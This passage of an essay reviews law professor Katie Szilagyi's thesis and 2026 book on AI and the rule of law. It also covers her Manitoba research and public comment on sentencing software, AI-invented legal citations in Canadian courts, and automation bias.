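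In her last case study, Szilagyi imagined models that draft laws and judgments by themselves. She put some of the thesis's questions to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and criticised its answers. This was an inventive way to end a thesis in 2022, but GPT-3's answers are now poor evidence of what a language model can do.

### The defence and the 2026 book

Szilagyi defended the thesis on 7 October 2022, according to the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The external examiner was Carys Craig, whose work on copyright Szilagyi had cited. By June 2024, her recent research projects included work on the effects of generative AI on law, according to UM Today's *Faculty of Law Celebrates 2024 Teaching Award winners* (2024).

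The University of Chicago Press published her book, *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence: Automated Narratives*, in September 2026. Szilagyi (2026) argues that machine learning and large language models undermine the "visioning function" of legal narratives, their use in imagining how society could be different, and so reduce interpretation to administration. She also argues that turning law into data weakens the limits on private power and makes a more equal society harder to reach, because the data come from a biased past. She proposes putting narrative back at the centre of law.

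The book almost certainly grew out of the thesis. Szilagyi keeps the same three parts and eight chapters in the same order, and the only real change in the chapter titles is that "Natural Language Processing" has become "Large Language Models". The emphasis seems to have shifted, though. The thesis abstract prominently features self-driving laws and the legal singularity, but the publisher's description of the book mentions neither and concentrates on tools lawyers can already use. The book is only about three months old, so most law journals have not had time to review it.

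### How much of the argument depends on weak machines?

In the introduction to the thesis, Szilagyi anticipates her critics by explaining that she wants to know what would happen to law if the futurists got what they wanted. She leaves aside whether a machine can judge because, she says, others have covered that thoroughly. This is a good way to set up the problem, because the problem would remain even if machines became more capable.

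But she doesn't always keep to it. In the same pages she argues that the futurists rely on technology that may never exist, that winning at the board game Go is very different from deciding a legal dispute, and that computers can't do real judging. These points were reasonable in 2022, but they have quickly become less convincing, and a case against automated judging shouldn't depend on them now.

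Her claim that a machine trained on the past can't imagine a different future is true of COMPAS, which can only sort people by what happened to others like them. It is not literally true of a language model. The written past includes Cover's essay and a great many dissents, and a lawyer can ask a model trained on such material to argue that a line of cases was wrong from the start. The remaining part of her claim is about who does the imagining. On Cover's account, a community changes its law by arguing over it and living with the result. A machine could write a brilliant dissent without anyone having fought for the change, and a more capable machine would have the same limitation.

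The arithmetic of fairness also applies to any tool that predicts imperfectly. The problem with arrest records remains too, because a more powerful model trained on them might just get better at predicting where the police will go.

Szilagyi's argument depends heavily on what the rule of law requires. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought its main point was to let people know the law and plan their lives around it. By that standard, a machine that tells everyone exactly what the law requires of them might improve on the courts, and Szilagyi concedes that this could look like "a perfect marriage". Microdirectives would still do badly by the standard of Lon Fuller, another of her sources. He held that laws should be general, public and stable, among other things, and a personal instruction that changes with the weather is hardly general or stable. But to reject a machine that applied clear, public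 rules well, she needs the more demanding view she takes from Cover and the Dutch legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, that citizens must be able to contest the law and help remake it.

At a panel in New York, Szilagyi heard a criminal law professor ask why a computer on a desk should make anyone more uncomfortable than the one inside a judge's skull, since nobody can see into either. She felt there was a difference but found it hard to put into words. Her best answer probably comes from Fuller, who thought law depends on a reciprocal relationship between those who govern and those who obey. Officials ask citizens to follow the rules, and in return must follow the rules themselves and answer for what they do. A machine can produce reasons, perhaps better ones than a tired judge, but it can't have obligations to anyone. A government could meet part of this objection by making a named official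 responsible for each automated decision, provided the official had the time and the power to overturn it.

Alarie's side has a strong reply, which is that the present system leaves most people out. He and Abdi Aidid set out the case at length in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), and he returned to the subject in *Superjustice* (2026). Alschner, an Ottawa law professor, notes in a review of the 2023 book that it starts from the premise that the legal system is failing and that access to justice remains an aspiration even in the richest countries. Szilagyi accuses the futurists of caring about efficiency above everything, but for someone who can't afford a lawyer, cost determines whether there is a hearing. A tenant trying to recover a $900 deposit will not pay a lawyer $3,000 to tell her story, and if she gives up, the landlord's story dominates even though no machine is involved.

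## Teaching, research projects and public comment in Manitoba, 2021 to 2026

Szilagyi finished the thesis and published the book while working as a law professor at the University of Manitoba in Winnipeg, where she had studied engineering. The university's Board of Governors confirmed her appointment on 19 May 2021, according to UM Today's *Katie Szilagyi News Archive*, and she started as an assistant professor on 1 July. She is now an associate professor and a faculty senator. She was probably promoted between October 2025, when a university notice still listed her as an assistant professor, and June 2026, when the faculty's website listed her as an associate professor.

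She teaches property law, privacy law, law and technology, and AI. She also seems to have brought her seminar "Law, Technology and the Future" from Ottawa. Chad Laferriere-Enns, a student in the course, used it to write a paper on the online sexual exploitation of women without their consent, which won the faculty's 2024 Muriel St. John Research Award for Women's Legal Issues. Parliament has since addressed one form of this exploitation in a June 2026 law that amends the Criminal Code to cover sexual deepfakes.

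In June 2024, at the end of her third year, Szilagyi won the Barney Sneiderman Award for Teaching Excellence, which the faculty gives to one professor a year. A year earlier she had received the Governor General's Gold Medal in the Humanities for her thesis, according to the University of Manitoba's *Research Report 2023-24*.

### Robots, farms and virtual property

Two of her Manitoba projects began with small grants that paid for student researchers. In one, she and Jim Young, a computer scientist, studied the ethics of social robots, machines built to talk to people, keep them company or teach them. The Faculty of Science funded the work, and Szilagyi and Young hired a master's student in computer science and a law student.

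EMILI, a Manitoba organisation that promotes digital farming, paid for the other project, a legal primer for farmers. A modern combine harvester can record the yield of each part of a field and send the figures to its manufacturer. The farmer may not know whether the manufacturer can pass them on to a seed company or to a bank considering a loan. Szilagyi's students read privacy policies, looked at how consumers approach big data and drafted preliminary text. Both projects were still under way when the faculty published the University of Manitoba's *Research Report Spring 2023* (2023), and Szilagyi's list of publications for the following year includes nothing from either.

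Her other farming project did produce a paper, *Smart farming and artificial intelligence in East Africa*, about what robots, sensors and AI would do for women who run small farms. The five co-authors, including Foster and Jeremy de Beer from Ottawa, met through Open AIR, a research network on African innovation. They presented an early version at We Robot in September 2021, and the journal *Smart Agricultural Technology* published the final version in February 2023.

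The early version, de Beer, Foster and colleagues' *Smart Farming and Governing AI in East Africa* (2021), identifies four assumptions in what governments, companies and international agencies say about smart farming. Two are that technology will solve the problem and that history doesn't matter, although the Green Revolution came to Africa with similar promises and disappointed. Another concerns ownership, and the last is that humans are separate from and above other living things. In the published paper, Foster and colleagues warn that the new systems could take control of women's labour and knowledge in a familiar colonial way, and they object to treating plants as mere things to optimise.

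The warning about control is easier to accept than the point about plants. If a company learns from a farmer which crops survive a dry year and then sells the advice back to her, she has lost something, whether or not plants have an inner life. But the argument is based largely on policy documents and scholarship, which can show what promoters assume without showing whether farmers end up better or worse off.

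The University of Manitoba also says Szilagyi has published and spoken on how blockchain affects the law, but it doesn't name any of the publications or talks. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single registrar controls it. This is awkward for property law, because somebody has to be able to correct the register after a fraud. In 2024 she published a related chapter with C. Fawcett, "Buying and Selling the Metaverse", about science fiction and the trade in digital data. The same year she contributed "Fragmenting Epistemologies", on the philosophical foundations of machine learning in law, to *Justice in the Age of Agnosis*, a book about how institutions produce ignorance. Her dean, Richard Jochelson, edited the book with James Gacek.

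The project most relevant to her public comments is a 2023 article on driver assistance systems, written with Jason Millar and two other colleagues. It covers legal liability and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Drivers learn to stop watching the road when a car steers itself well for an hour, yet they may still be responsible for a crash.

### Sentencing software

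Szilagyi urged caution about sentencing software in July 2023. According to UM Today's *UM law professor urges caution in AI-driven sentencing systems* (2023), she argued that the software could inherit old prejudices and that sentencing needs human judgement and empathy. Her thesis gave similar reasons.

Canadian judges have been cautious too. *Canada* (2026), a University of Oxford survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, found no reports of predictive tools being used in sentencing or pretrial detention by June 2026. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines warn judges against delegating decisions to AI. In September 2025 the Federal Court promised not to use AI in making judgments or orders without first consulting the public. By then Szilagyi had lectured to the judges of Manitoba's Court of King's Bench and to the National Judicial Institute, so some judges had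 heard her arguments in person, though they had many other reasons to be cautious.

Some Canadian police forces also use predictive software. Police in Vancouver use GeoDASH to forecast where break-ins will happen. Calgary's police and the Ontario Provincial Police use Palantir's Gotham, which can identify people who may be involved in future crimes. The Ontario force won't disclose what it uses Gotham for. Szilagyi's worry about biased arrest records applies at least as much to these programs.

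Canadian prisons have used statistical tools to score prisoners' risk for years. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged several of these tools, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to use accurate information. The trial judge had found the tools susceptible to cultural bias, and the service had never researched whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The ruling supports Szilagyi's concern about bias, but its remedy is much narrower than hers. A tool shown to work for Indigenous prisoners would satisfy the ruling, even if it left out the prisoner's own history.

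### Why chatbots invent cases

In early 2024 a British Columbia judge reprimanded the lawyer Chong Ke for citing two cases that ChatGPT had made up. Szilagyi told CBC, the national broadcaster, that this happens because a language model predicts which words should come next and does not look up facts, as quoted in UM Today's *Lawyer warns ‘integrity of the entire system in jeopardy’* (2024). Legal citations are especially easy to fake in this way because each follows a pattern of two names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. A model that has learned the pattern can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist.

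Her account fits the chatbots of 2024 better than current ones, many of which can search for a case and read it before citing it. But invented cases have become much more common in court. Courtready, a Canadian access-to-justice group, counted seven decisions about them in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026). These figures don't measure whether the tools have got better or worse, because far more people now use them and judges have learned to look for invented cases.

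Judges seem to punish dishonesty more than the mistake itself. Ke apologised and had not meant to deceive anyone, so the judge refused to award special costs against her and made her pay only for the extra expense she had caused. An Ontario judge dropped contempt proceedings against another lawyer, who had admitted using ChatGPT, apologised and promised to take courses. Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended a lawyer in July 2026 after finding that she had lied about using it, as Mach (2026) reported in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*. The following month, Quebec's Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 for filing four invented cases after a lawyer had told him they didn't exist, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

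In June 2026, Ontario's tribunal also ordered an already suspended lawyer who was representing himself to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest amount in Canada.

About 81% of the decisions in Courtready's count involve people without a lawyer. CBC's *AI ‘gone awry’ made up case law, a Manitoba court says* (2026) reports that the court's complaint didn't surprise experts, who said AI tools are easy to use and the justice system is hard to reach. This fits Alarie's complaint about access to justice. Fines may deter careless lawyers, but people who can't afford a lawyer will still need help.

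### "Maintaining the Rule of Law in the Age of AI"

Szilagyi's fullest public statement outside her academic work is *Maintaining the Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, an article she wrote in October 2024 for the American website Just Security. In it she raised three concerns for the "Justice AI Initiative", which the United States Department of Justice had begun to report to President Biden on AI in the justice system.

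She first questions whether technologically neutral law is enough. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, had argued that existing laws still apply, so discrimination by AI is still discrimination. Monaco was drawing on Judge Frank Easterbrook, who said in a 1997 talk that a course on cyberspace law made no more sense than one on "the law of the horse". He argued that general legal subjects would teach students anything useful in the horse cases better than a course collecting those cases.

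Szilagyi agrees that good statutes are usually at least somewhat neutral. But she objects that AI adapts, sometimes in ways its own programmers can't explain, while law depends on deliberation and on known criteria for a decision. She fears that if officials hand decisions to such systems, the rule of law will become rule *by* law, in which a government uses law to control people without facing the usual checks itself.

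Canada has since become a fair test of this. Its proposed AI statute lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the government had not reintroduced it by June 2026. Judges have therefore mostly relied on old rules, which have worked reasonably well. Citing a fake case is an abuse of process whether a person or a machine invented it, and the duty in *Ewert* covers any kind of information about a prisoner. But old rules help only if somebody finds out that a machine was involved. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench, the Federal Court and the Yukon's courts now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI in preparing submissions, while Alberta's courts don't. A federal privacy bill introduced in June 2026 would make companies disclose automated decisions with serious effects on people, but it applies to the private sector, so it is unlikely to make public how the Ontario police use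 Gotham.

Her second, related concern is that private companies bring profit motives and trade secrets into public work. Her examples are again COMPAS and Clearview AI. Police in at least six Canadian cities reportedly used Clearview before privacy commissioners found in 2021 that it had broken the law, and the company then stopped operating in Canada. The commissioners acted only after the company had collected about three billion images.

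Automation bias is the third concern, and perhaps the most important in her view. She has seen ChatGPT produce lists of real cases with a few invented ones mixed in, all in the correct format. A reader who finds that the first six are real may well not check the last two. Human review therefore offers little reassurance, because reviewers grow less careful as they come to trust the machine.

This is a good criticism of what Canadian courts now require. In *Hussein v Canada* (2025), a lawyer had relied on a legal research platform, Visto.ai, without verifying its citations. The Federal Court called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool" but ordered costs, and said that lawyers must declare its use and a human must check the result. For citations alone, the weakness she describes is easy to fix, since ordinary software can look up all eight cases without the lapses that boredom causes in people.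 Checking whether a real case supports the argument is much harder. The Ontario lawyer who had to pay $31,150 had also cited genuine cases that had nothing to do with his point.

### Law offices, judges' chambers and the tax agency

Szilagyi expects lawyers to use generative AI. In March 2025 she told The Canadian Press that many already used it for tasks such as drafting memos, and she pointed to the "huge amount of investment" in legal technology, as quoted in UM Today's *Does artificial intelligence deserve a seat in Canada’s courtrooms?* (2025). A LexisNexis study that year found that more than half of Canadian lawyers who knew about generative AI used it at work. LexisNexis sells such tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the number of court decisions about them also suggests that many lawyers use them.

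From December 2025 to March 2026, Quebec's Superior Court gave judges an AI chatbot for translation, terminology and references. The court's own evaluation found that AI could help with preparatory work without compromising judges' independence or rigour. Courts in British Columbia are testing automatic transcription. At his annual news conference in June 2026, Chief Justice Richard Wagner called AI both promising and problematic for the courts (Bronskill, 2026, *Artificial intelligence ‘promising and problematic’ for courts, chief justice says*).

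None of this is automated judging. Szilagyi accepts in the Just Security article that AI can relieve people of tedious work. But the Quebec trial lasted only about fourteen weeks, and the habit she worries about takes time to form. A better test would be to plant errors in the chatbot's answers after a year or two of use and count how many the judges catch.

In October 2025 she argued on CBC that generative AI would not fix the Canada Revenue Agency's call centres. The Auditor General had just found that taxpayers often couldn't get through, or got wrong information when they did, according to UM Today's *Why A-I Won’t Fix the CRA’s Call Centre Problem* (2025). This is probably the weakest of her public positions. A chatbot can answer many callers at once, and to improve accuracy it only has to be right more often than the human agents, who were often wrong. Her concern about automation bias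 still applies, since a caller who trusts a fluent wrong answer may file a wrong return and owe a penalty. The agency could reduce that risk by giving callers a written record of the advice and honouring it even if it is wrong.
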